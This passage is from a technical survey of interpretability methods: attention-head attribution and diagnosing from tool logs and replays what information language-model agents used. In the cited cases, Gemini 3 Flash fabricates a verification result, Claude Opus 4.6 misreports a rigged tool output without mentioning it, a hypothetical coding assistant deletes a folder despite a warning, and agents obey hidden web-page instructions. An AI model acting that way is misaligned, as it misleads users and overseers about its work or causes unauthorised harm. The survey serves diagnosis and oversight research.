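The missing step turns out to be fairly simple algebra. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of tokens is the product of a query and a key, and both are linear functions of the residual stream. If *x*<sub>i</sub> is the vector at the attending token and *x*<sub>j</sub> the vector at the earlier one, then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

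The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed. So if each vector is a sum of parts, the score is a sum over pairs of parts, one from each vector.

Kamath and colleagues get the parts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features. With *f* for a feature's direction, *a* for its activation at token *i* and *c* for its activation at token *j*, this gives

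$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{m}\sum_{n} a_m c_n\, f_m^\top W_{QK} f_n + \text{bias terms} + \text{error terms}$$

The bias terms come from a constant that the autoencoder adds to every vector, and the error terms come from the part of each vector that its features don't capture. Kamath and colleagues call the result query-key attribution. The calculation has to include any rotation for position, as it does when recomputing attention weights.

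Suppose the coding assistant is about to name a tool, and one head gives the last word of the warning a score of 4.0. The main pairs might contribute as follows:

| Feature where the assistant is writing | Paired with "prohibition" at the warning | Paired with "names this folder" at the warning |
|---|---|---|
| "About to choose a tool" | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| "Working on this folder" | −0.4 | 3.1 |

These add up to 3.2, and the bias and error terms account for the other 0.8. Nearly all of the score comes from a match between the folder the assistant is working on and the one in the warning. The prohibition lowers the score slightly.

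Real lists are much longer. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that the number of pairs can grow with the square of the number of features, so 50 active features at each token would give 2,500 pairs. Investigators usually sort the pairs by size and read the top few.

There is good evidence that such pairs influence attention. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used only the weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models to predict which features would concentrate a token's attention on a few others. They then removed those features while the models ran. Depending on the model and layer, this changed the token's attention a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable feature did.

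### Head loadings

A query-key attribution explains one head's score, but a large model has too many heads to examine them all. Kamath and colleagues choose among them by calculating how much of an edge each head carried. For a source feature with direction *v*<sub>s</sub> and a target feature with direction *v*<sub>t</sub>, the part of the edge that passes through attention is

$$\sum_{h} a_s a_t \left(v_t^\top O_h V_h v_s\right)\alpha_h(p_s, p_t)$$

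Here *a*<sub>s</sub> and *a*<sub>t</sub> are the features' activations, *V*<sub>h</sub> and *O*<sub>h</sub> are the head's value and output matrices, and *α*<sub>h</sub> is its attention weight between the two positions. Each term in the sum is one head's loading.

A head with a large attention weight can have a small loading. Suppose the activations multiply to 2. A head with a weight of 0.9 and a bracket of 0.01 has a loading of 0.018, while a head with a weight of 0.3 and a bracket of 0.8 has a loading of 0.48. The second head therefore contributes far more to this edge.

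The formula works only for features in neighbouring layers. Over ten layers of 32 heads each, information could take more than a million billion routes, because in each layer it can pass through any head or skip them all. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses a single attention layer. But with this method, influence through the feed-forward parts is no longer linear, so those edges may hold only for the prompt in question.

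In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads with high loadings attended both to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from "Sally" only where these heads computed their keys. The model then predicted other typical names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to change 3–10% of all heads to get this result, probably because other heads compensate. When they froze the attention of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

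Another of their examples shows how little the attended token can reveal. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, heads at the colour word attend to "banana", but one group attends more when the fruit and colour match, and another attends more when they don't. When Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in these heads' queries, the first group attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A map averaged over all the heads could look much the same for both answers.

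### How a model picks an answer from a list

Multiple-choice questions are a useful test because the model's main problem is working out which option to attend to. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answered "B". The early attribution graph traced this answer to the letter B in the list, but didn't explain why the model preferred B to A or C.

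The head loadings pointed to a fairly small set of heads. In these heads, "correct answer" features at option B interacted with the constant term on the query side, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers whatever the task. The same features also interacted with a query feature that is active when the model needs to answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthened this tendency.

To check this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on option B's tokens in the input to the heads' keys. In further runs, they also strengthened these features on option A or option C. These interventions changed the model's answer, which supports their explanation. They couldn't fully trace how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error terms hid most of what came from other tokens.

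The same method can explain why heads fail to attend to something. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary experiments with 129 two-option questions, which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered perfectly. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The "correct answer" features were still stronger on the right option in 93% of cases, but the heads that normally select it gave both options similar attention.

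Instead, a query feature linked to refusing a request and offering an alternative interacted negatively with key features for harmful content, which lowered the scores. The refusal feature's interaction with the "correct answer" features was negligible. Weakening the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%. Weakening a harm feature on the correct option did not reliably help, though strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The explanation therefore seems right about the query but incomplete about the keys.

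The blog post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out that if a prompt lists the options before the question, the model can't mark the correct option as it reads the list, because it hasn't seen the question yet. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct still answered 91.8% of one set of questions correctly in that order, compared with 98.6% in the usual order. Across three combinations of Llama model and task, nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer in both orders. The post infers that these models mainly use some mechanism other than marking the correct option, even when the question comes first.

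The point about order is sound, so "correct answer" features on the options can't be the whole explanation. The evidence from the heads is weaker because, as the author partly acknowledges, one head can respond to different features in different prompts. That evidence also comes from models other than Claude, so it doesn't contradict the experiments on Claude.

### Competition between tokens

Query-key attribution explains a token's score, but the token's attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. With only two tokens, a score of 4 gives a weight of 0.88 if the other token's score is 2 and 0.12 if it is 6. A term that raises every score equally has no effect on where the head attends, even if it is the largest term in the attribution.

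Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't automatically pick out the interactions that kept a head from attending elsewhere. It calculates attributions, including negative ones, for every token, but someone has to look for those interactions by hand. A simple way to start is to choose one competing token and subtract its attributions, pair by pair, from those of the attended token. Any term that raised both scores equally then cancels out.

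### One head across many texts

An explanation that works for one prompt may not describe what a head does in general. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining a head over a wide range of text. The tool shows the examples with the strongest attention, groups similar queries and keys, and calculates feature attributions for any pair of tokens.

Luger and colleagues used this method on the head that helps select multiple-choice answers, but none of the head's strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to have a broader role in repeating earlier content that the model has marked as relevant. Its query and key features differed between kinds of text, and the researchers aren't sure whether it has one behaviour or many similar ones.

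#### A head with three behaviours

Earlier work had found that one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps track the width of lines of text by attending from one line break to a previous one. HeadVis also showed two other behaviours. The model splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. The head does the same with long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which suggests that the behaviours are distinct.

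When Luger and colleagues tested the year behaviour one year at a time, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The attributions had suggested a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999, because they paired a feature for "1" with one for the particular three digits that followed. Attributions for a few prompts can't establish a general rule, so it's worth testing the rule on new inputs.

#### A head that attends to the odd one out

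Another head mostly attended between places, people and teams, with no obvious pattern. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

The head's weights show how this happens. Luger and colleagues subtracted the average query and key, then compared each country's query with the keys of various cities. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. It averaged −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. Countries and their own cities had a positive similarity of 0.17 in the residual stream, before the head's weights acted on them.

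So the head seems to attend to the foreign city because it suppresses attention to the other four cities, not because the foreign city matches the country. This competition between tokens matters because an attribution for the foreign city alone could look unremarkable, since the important interactions are the negative ones at the other four.

#### Why "Ivory" attended to "a"

In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87, though nothing about the word "a" explains why.

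In query-key attribution, the strongest pair was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written Zambian features into the residual stream at "a". The later head responded to those features.

When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it fell to 0.10. This fits the suppression of places that belong together. But the median for the other 51 African countries was only 0.27, so the head didn't respond to all foreign countries as strongly as to Ivory Coast. Luger and colleagues say they understand only part of what the head does, and many of its other examples don't clearly fit the pattern.

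Totalling the attention weights by segment would mislead here, as it would with the question mark in the chemist's example. The weight on "a" would count towards the sentence about laughing, although the information came from the charity's name. If a head attends strongly to a seemingly irrelevant token, the owner should check which earlier heads wrote to that position.

### Methods that don't need a dictionary of features

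Query-key attribution requires a dictionary of features trained for the model being studied. HeadVis used one with 10 million features, but even large dictionaries leave errors. Two methods from 2026 work directly with a head's queries, keys and weights instead.

#### Contrastive covariances

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a property that the investigator suspects matters. For many queries *q*, they collect a key *k*<sub>+</sub> that matches the query on this property and a key *k*<sub>−</sub> that doesn't, while keeping other properties the same as far as possible. They then compute

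$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k_+^\top] - \mathbb{E}[q k_-^\top]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the examples. Take a query of (2, 1), a matching key of (3, 1) and a non-matching key of (0, 1):

$$\begin{pmatrix}6 & 2\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}0 & 2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}6 & 0\\ 3 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The keys share the same second number, so it cancels, leaving only the number that depends on the property. Singular value decomposition then splits Δ*C* into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys. The number of pairs needed to reproduce almost all of Δ*C* shows how many dimensions the property takes up in that head.

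Lee and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Each prompt listed nine objects and the box each was in, followed by a question about one of the objects. Some heads attended to the correct box. They found that these heads use the object's place in the list, which usually took up two or three dimensions, and its identity, which took up nine or ten. Swapping either part of the key between two boxes moved some of the attention to the wrong box. Swapping both parts moved most of it, while swapping random directions had almost no effect.

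The method also shows how much of a score the chosen properties explain. The investigator splits the query into a part for place, a part for identity and a remainder, which splits the score in the same way. If the place and identity parts overlap, how much of the score each explains depends on which one the investigator removes first.

The main drawback is that the investigator has to know what to look for. In tests on artificial data, the method also failed to recover the correct number of dimensions when a head had too few to keep the properties separate. But it suits a narrow question like the one about the warning. The owner could write many pairs of inputs that name the same folder, with only one input in each pair forbidding its deletion, and measure how much of the head's score depends on the prohibition.

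#### Attention-causal communication

Attention-causal communication doesn't require a guess in advance. It looks for the smallest set of earlier contributions without which a head wouldn't have attended to a token. The latest version, ACC++, comes from Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. It applies singular value decomposition to the head's own matrix, which splits the score into separate channels:

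$$s_{ij} \propto \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each channel *k* has a query direction *u*<sub>k</sub>, a key direction *v*<sub>k</sub> and a strength *σ*<sub>k</sub>. ACC++ treats each earlier component's contribution to each channel as a separate candidate, or signal. It then works as follows:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens between which it attends strongly.
2. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal contributed to the attention weight.
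3. Remove the signal with the highest estimate and recompute the weight.
4. Repeat step 3 until the weight falls below a threshold.
5. Apply the same procedure to the heads that wrote the removed signals, and continue back through the model.

ACC++ targets the attention weight after the softmax, so it accounts for competition between tokens and gives no credit to a signal that raises every score equally. This seems to make a large difference. On prompts like the earlier one about Mary and John, the previous version found an average of 7,086 connections in Gemma 2 2B, while ACC++ found 215. ACC++ needs only one ordinary run of the model to collect the activations.

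ACC++ also showed that one head can do the same job in response to different signals. GPT-2 small completes "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" with "Kelly". Head 9 in layer 9 attends to "Kelly" partly because four earlier heads have marked it as the second item in a pair. When the correct name comes first, that mark would be on the wrong name, and the same head responds to more general cues about sentence structure. So finding the same heads in two kinds of multiple-choice prompt doesn't prove that the model uses the same mechanism for both.

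Another language model wrote these descriptions of signals from texts where each signal was strong. A judge model could match a description to such texts better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in Gemma 2 2B, the largest model tested. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and the method doesn't trace what caused a feed-forward part to write a signal.

The three methods have different uses:

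| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key attribution | A trained dictionary of features | Leaves competition between tokens for the investigator to examine |
| Contrastive covariances | Many matched examples of a suspected property | Misses properties that nobody thought to test |
| ACC++ | One run of the model and a threshold | Many signals have no clear description |

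### When several heads share a behaviour

All three methods explain one head at a time, which may be too narrow. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained replacements for attention layers whose features could each draw on several heads. When they limited each feature to one head, the replacements usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret.

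Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found more direct evidence in a small model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces that can extend across heads. One head in the second layer gave about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but this depended on a piece of the layer's query weights that also affected other heads. Removing that piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other piece of the query weights had no noticeable effect.

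Splitting the weights also revealed another pair of pieces, mainly in one head, that made forms of "to be" attend to an earlier "it", as in "it is". The attention often went to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. Someone who saw only examples where "it" was the subject of the verb might have concluded that the head finds subjects.

It's unclear how common shared behaviours are in large models. Luger and colleagues suspect that they exist but had no confirmed example of one that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together. The coding assistant's response to the warning may be shared in this way, so before rejecting an explanation, the owner should change the keys of all the heads with high loadings at once, as when testing for backup heads.

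## Working out from a tool log which information an agent used

Developers who build agents on closed models can't inspect attention heads, but they usually have a tool log. The log can rule out many explanations, and with some extra work it can show the step where the agent lost or ignored a piece of information.

### From an available tool to a used result

Several things must happen before a tool's result can influence an answer. Suppose the coding assistant had a tool named list_files, and the assistant's owner wants to know whether it used the listing of the folder it deleted.

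| Step | Evidence in the log | What could still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The tool was available | The tool's definition in the input | The assistant never called it |
| The assistant called it | A request with arguments | The request named the wrong folder |
| The tool returned a result | The returned text | The software shortened the text or saved it to a file |
| The result entered the context | The text in the model's next input | The model ignored it |
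| The answer relied on the result | Usually none | |

Only the last step counts as use, but if an earlier step didn't happen, the agent can't have used the information. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was instructed to call a verification tool before continuing. It made up a result without calling any tool, which is obvious from the log.

In another case from the same study, the model did call a verification tool and then reported that the timestamps were fully aligned. But the tool doesn't check whether the events were physically possible given their locations, and they weren't. Every step in the table up to the fourth had taken place, but the model's conclusion was still unsupported.

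The fourth step is easy to overlook. Many agent systems now save long results to a file and give the model only a pointer or a short preview. The tool's record then contains the full result, but the model may have seen only a file name. The owner should therefore check the exact text that the software sent to the model. The owner may also want to ask who could have edited the log, since Wang and colleagues found little reporting of safeguards against tampering in the work they surveyed.

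### Linking results to later calls

A dependency graph can give an overview of a long run. Each tool call is a node, and an arrow from call *i* to call *j* means that the result of *i* supplied part of the arguments of *j*. For example, if get_user returns user_id=123 and the agent later passes user_id=123 to get_order, an arrow goes from get_user to get_order.

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, built such graphs automatically for Qwen3-32B working as a customer service agent for a simulated shop. Their rule works as follows:

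1. Write the earlier result and the later call's arguments as plain text, with every run of spaces reduced to one.
2. Look for a stretch of at least four characters that appears in both, with the same capital letters.
3. If there is one, draw an arrow.

Matching text between a tool's result and later calls misses any value that the agent changed before passing it on. If one tool returns a list of three orders and the agent passes the number 3 to the next tool, the texts don't match. It also misses control flow, where a result determines what the agent does next without supplying any of the arguments. An agent might issue a refund because a check returned "eligible", but the refund request would contain nothing from that check. These control-flow links may matter most for questions about safety. For example, a warning that stopped a deletion would normally leave no text in a later call.

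Other links are wrong. In the example above, the number 123 has only three characters, too few to match by itself, so the match depends on the field name user_id. But the field name is long enough to match by itself, so the rule as stated would also link a record for customer 123 to a later call about customer 456. The rule can also attribute to a tool information that the user supplied. If a customer types an order number and a tool repeats it in its result, the graph will have an arrow from that tool to every later call that uses the number.

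Sun and Kazakov checked their rule against a stricter one that accepts only a complete ID passed on in an ID field. The stricter rule kept 312 of 414 arrows, so the other 102 rested on overlapping text alone. Some of those may still be real, because an agent can also reuse an address or a product name. About a quarter of the arrows are therefore doubtful, but that share is only a rough guide because the study's main text gives a count of 286 arrows for the same 1,129 pairs of calls.

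Wang and colleagues treat a path along which content could have flowed as a candidate link, meaning a possible contribution. The strength of the evidence for a link depends on the matching text. If the agent passes on a 12-digit order number that appeared in only one earlier result, it almost certainly got the number there. A match on a common value such as "true" or "2026" provides almost no evidence.

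### When the answer contradicts the tool

A log can show that an answer disagrees with a tool's result without showing why. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Automated tests had found that the model sometimes ignored tool results that were inaccurate or surprising.

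In this case, the user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The model called the tool, received a rigged result of 492, and told the user that the answer was 491 without mentioning the difference. Its instructions described tool results as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also told it to report results accurately.

Several explanations fit this log. The model might have miscopied the number, or noticed the error and corrected it without saying so. It might have planned to mislead the user about what the tool returned. Or it might already have had its own answer and given the tool's result little weight.

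Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first used a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models that translate activations into text and back. Its descriptions suggested that Claude had calculated 491 in advance and used that stored answer instead of the tool's result. The descriptions also mentioned deception and something being incorrect, but only at the token where Claude gave the misreported answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive.

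Such descriptions often contain invented details, so the researchers also computed an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem, before the tool call. When Claude wrote its answer, it attended to the tool's result, where an "ends in 92" feature was active, but more strongly to this early answer.

Both methods indicate that the model had an answer before it called the tool. This agreement is useful because the methods are likely to fail in different ways. The autoencoder can produce a plausible but false explanation, while the graph depends on gradients and a separate dictionary of features. The graph also slightly corrects the explanation by showing that the tool's result did compete with the early answer. The graph doesn't test the claim about deception, which is based on where certain words appeared in the autoencoder's descriptions. A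 more direct test of the main explanation would be to weaken the "ends in 91" features and see whether the answer becomes 492.

This case was noticed only because the tool returned a wrong answer. If the tool had worked, the log would have shown 491 as both the tool's output and Claude's answer, and almost anyone would have concluded that Claude used the tool. But Claude could still have answered from its own calculation, just as the chemist's agent answered from memory.

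### When an agent answers from a different file

In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) got much more information from a log by rerunning the simulations that agents had requested. They gave the agents 158 multiple-choice questions that required running PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and minerals. PHREEQC is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, so rerunning all 11,007 simulations showed exactly what each one had produced.

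Each PHREEQC simulation writes a report. In one condition, the agent received the report directly in its input. In another, it received a table of contents and had to open the sections it wanted. The agent could also have PHREEQC write chosen values to a second file, which gives them with more digits.

For the 137 questions with numeric answers, Zhang and colleagues determined whether the agent's simulations ever produced the correct value, whether that value reached the agent, and whether the agent then chose it:

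| Model | Report delivered as | Produced the value | Saw it, if produced | Answered correctly, if seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Text in the input | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | File with contents list | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Text in the input | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | File with contents list | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Text in the input | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
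| GPT-5.4 | File with contents list | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |

Multiplying across a row gives the share of runs in which all three things happened. For GPT-5.2, this is

$$0.650 \times 0.966 \times 0.953 = 0.60$$

with the report in the input and 0.47 with the report in a file. The simulations were about equally good in both conditions, so most of the loss came later.

When the report was in a file, the three GPT models left it unopened in 42% to 60% of runs and usually relied instead on the second file they had defined themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left it unopened in about 10% of runs.

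In one question, the agent had to find the pH after a reaction step. The report gave 2.751, which was option B. GPT-5.1 never opened the report. It read 2.75065 in its own file, truncated it to 2.750, and chose option A. When the value shown to the model would round to the right option but truncate to a wrong one, GPT-5.2 chose the truncated option in 26 of 35 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1 of 35.

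This error identifies the source unusually clearly. An agent can get 2.750 by truncating 2.75065, but not from a report that gives 2.751. Most logs don't contain such a clue because every copy of a fact looks the same. An investigator could create one by giving the same figure a different number of digits in each file.

To separate reading results from running simulations, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on each of 131 questions. They then continued each run from that point three times with the report in the input and three times with the contents list. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report and 61.8% with the contents list, a difference of 9.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5). The agent couldn't run new simulations in this test, so the lower accuracy must have come from how it received the report.

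They also tested two instructions. Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help, and GPT-5.2 still truncated in 17 of 25 risky cases. Telling them that the report was authoritative and to answer from it almost eliminated the skipping. Agents that saw the correct value then answered correctly about 99% of the time. This is good evidence that the choice of file caused most of these errors and that poor rounding resulted from that choice. File choice doesn't explain all the errors, since GPT-5.1 was still about five points less accurate than when the report was in its input.

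Even here, seeing a value and answering with it doesn't prove that the agent used it. Depending on the set-up, 5% to 31% of the correct numeric answers came from runs in which the agent had never seen the correct value. Most of these agents had picked the nearest option. The tests also ran without any extended-reasoning setting, so current agents may check their sources more carefully.

### Whether a model follows its own intermediate work

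Agents often write a checklist, a plan or a database query before they decide. These appear in the log alongside the tool results, and a reader will naturally assume the decision was based on them.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 12 open-weight models in *Breaking the Chain*. In each of their four tasks, a fixed calculation turns the model's intermediate work into its decision. In one, the model marks a chemistry answer against a list of true-or-false criteria, and the marks add up to a grade. They changed some of the marks, gave the edited list back to the model and asked for the grade again. Because the calculation is fixed, each edited list has exactly one correct grade.

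Qwen3-32B's grade agreed with its own list 85% of the time before the edit, and both before and after the edit 75% of the time. On three of the four tasks, this drop averaged roughly 20 percentage points across models. The drop was largest for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, when it predicted the output of short programs. Its answer matched its written trace of the program in 74% of cases, but matched both the original and the edited trace in only 16%. The model could apparently work out the answer from the code without the trace.

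Models also followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that corrected one. So a person who corrects an agent's checklist can't assume that the agent will change its decision to match.

Somov and colleagues then gave eight of the models a tool that performed the final calculation. The model only had to pass the checklist or other intermediate work to the tool, whose output counted as the decision. In most combinations of model and task, the drop shrank to less than 3 points.

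This result offers limited reassurance, because the new test requires much less of the model. A model passes if it copies the edited list into the tool call, even if it would have reached a different decision by itself. The tool's output is also the final decision, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 could report 491 after its tool had returned 492. The result does support building agents whose software takes the decision directly from the tool. The log then shows what the decision depended on, because the model cannot override it later.

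Stronger instructions did not reliably make the model follow edits to its intermediate work. When the prompt called that work "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", Qwen3-8B's score for staying consistent before and after the edit rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on grading but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on fact-checking. Training the model to prefer answers that followed the edits raised the grading score to 0.73 but didn't help with fact-checking. The researchers switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, so these figures may not apply to models that think at length before answering.

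### Comparing attribution with diagnosis from the log

Another way to use a log is to give it to a second language model and ask what went wrong. Chaduvula and colleagues compared this approach, which they call trace-based diagnosis, with feature attribution. They concluded that, of the two, only trace-based diagnosis can reliably diagnose failures in agents.

GPT-5 read the logs of 50 airline customer service tasks and 33 web research tasks. Without access to the outcomes, it assessed each run on six criteria, such as whether the agent chose suitable tools and accurately tracked the state of the task. In the airline tasks, it found state-tracking errors in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 38% of runs with such an error and 74% of runs without one.

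For attribution, Chaduvula and colleagues first showed that SHAP and a related method gave fairly stable results on a simple classifier of job advertisements. They then turned GPT-5's verdicts on each airline run into six yes-or-no values and trained a small statistical model to predict success from them. They used SHAP to find which of the six values mattered most to that small model.

This isn't a fair test of attribution, because SHAP never received the agent's input or any information about the agent's own model. It couldn't have identified the step where a run went wrong, since the six values contain no information about steps. Tang and colleagues' recursive tracing, which follows a claim back through tool calls to its sources, would have been a much stronger baseline.

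The comparison also doesn't establish that the diagnoses were right. GPT-5 reached its verdicts by reading the logs, and nobody corrected the supposed error and reran the agent to see whether it would succeed. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions are mainly correlational. Some of the patterns are also odd. For example, incorrect tool use was more common in successful airline runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), perhaps because agents that attempted more also made more small mistakes.

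The samples are also small. Only two of the web research tasks succeeded, so comparisons between success and failure there mean very little. The airline percentages correspond to 31 successes and 19 failures, although the paper elsewhere reports 28 and 22.

Tool logs and attribution maps are better suited to different questions. If the coding assistant deleted a folder it had earlier listed as in use, examining the log could quickly reveal the contradiction. An attribution map could help show which text influenced the choice of delete_folder. Neither method can replace the other, and both need testing.

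### Tracing an action to its source in a long run

A fairer comparison of attribution methods needs a common task and reference answers. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,351 agent runs for this purpose in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. In 409 the agent carried out the user's task, in 532 it did something unsafe, and in 410 it refused to do something unsafe. They divided each run into components, such as a user message or a tool call together with its result. An attribution method has to rank all the components that precede the action being explained by how much they contributed to it.

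Each run has one component labelled as the main cause. For example, if the agent obeyed hidden instructions in a web page, the label would go to the tool call that returned the page. Some unsafe runs also have labels for the steps in between.

Chen and colleagues tested two simple methods. The incremental method reveals the run one component at a time and records how much each addition raises the log-probability of the action:

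$$s_i = \log p(y \mid c_1, \ldots, c_i) - \log p(y \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{i-1})$$

where *y* is the action and *c* stands for the components. The other method is leave-one-out, applied to one component at a time. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first. The last column shows what someone would score by always choosing the component just before the action, calculated from the study's counts.

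| Action | Incremental | Leave-one-out | Always the last component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out the task | 62.1% | 37.2% | 28.6% |
| Did something unsafe | 34.1% | 54.1% | 35.6% |
| Refused | 15.4% | 69.7% | 50.1% |
| All | 36.9% | 53.7% | 37.9% |

Over the whole benchmark, the incremental method did slightly worse than always choosing the last component. Leave-one-out did clearly better, but its accuracy depended heavily on the distance between the cause and the action. For unsafe actions, it identified the cause 85.2% of the time when the cause came immediately before the action, and 36.8% of the time otherwise.

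Leave-one-out did worst on ordinary tasks, where the main cause is usually the user's request. This is probably because the agent's later steps also reveal what the user wanted, so deleting only the request changes little. The incremental method doesn't have this problem because it scores the request before those later steps exist.

The labels limit what these scores can show. One language model wrote them and another checked them, with some human review, but nobody tested them by removing the labelled component and rerunning the agent. A method could therefore score lower for correctly finding an influence that the labellers hadn't expected. Agreement with these labels measures plausibility more than faithfulness. The benchmark is useful for finding methods that overlook distant causes, but a high score wouldn't prove that a method identifies the actual causes.

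### Replaying a run with one result changed

An investigator can test whether an answer relied on a tool's result by changing the result and running the agent again from that point. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) propose requiring this kind of evidence, or an estimation method already validated against such tests, for any claim that an agent failed because of something in its history.

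Suppose list_files had described the deleted folder as "last opened in 2019", and the owner suspects that this detail led to the deletion. A replay could go like this:

1. Decide what to count, here whether the assistant calls delete_folder on that folder.
2. Restore the conversation and all the files to their state just after list_files returned, in a copy of the project where a deletion does no harm.
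3. Change "last opened in 2019" to "last opened yesterday", and leave everything else alone. If the date appears elsewhere, change it there too.
4. Continue the run many times from the changed state, and equally often from the unchanged one.
5. Compare how often the assistant deletes the folder.

The unchanged runs show how much the outcome varies by chance. If the assistant deletes the folder in 80% of them, two runs from the same state will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

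Now suppose it deletes the folder in 16 of 20 unchanged runs and 9 of 20 changed ones. The difference between the two rates is 0.35. An approximate 95% interval is

$$0.35 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{20}} = 0.35 \pm 0.28$$

The date probably mattered, but the effect could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.63. With 100 runs of each kind and the same rates, the margin of error would shrink to about ±0.13.

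Some replay methods try to find the step responsible for a failure automatically. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several corrections to a step, reruns everything after it, and counts the step as responsible if at least one correction turns failure into success. This criterion can easily mislead when the agent's behaviour is random. If an unchanged rerun would succeed 20% of the time, the chance of at least one success in five reruns is 67%, even if the corrections make no difference. A correction may also fix a run that failed for another reason.

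*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead has the same agent repeat a step and measures how the whole distribution of outcomes shifts. This handles randomness better. Rerunning from an early step also reruns every later one, so the method includes a rule to avoid blaming the early step for what happens afterwards. Shah validated it on artificial examples with known causes.

An unchanged outcome is harder to interpret than a changed one. Sun and Kazakov altered an ID in one tool result in each of 120 runs, but only 32 of the changes affected a field that a later step needed. The number of successful runs went from 15 to 22, a difference that chance could easily produce. Because most of the edits missed the fields that mattered, the success counts alone don't show that the IDs were unimportant. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore ask for a check that the test can detect an effect. The owner could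 include one edit that should obviously change the outcome, such as a listing with the folder removed.

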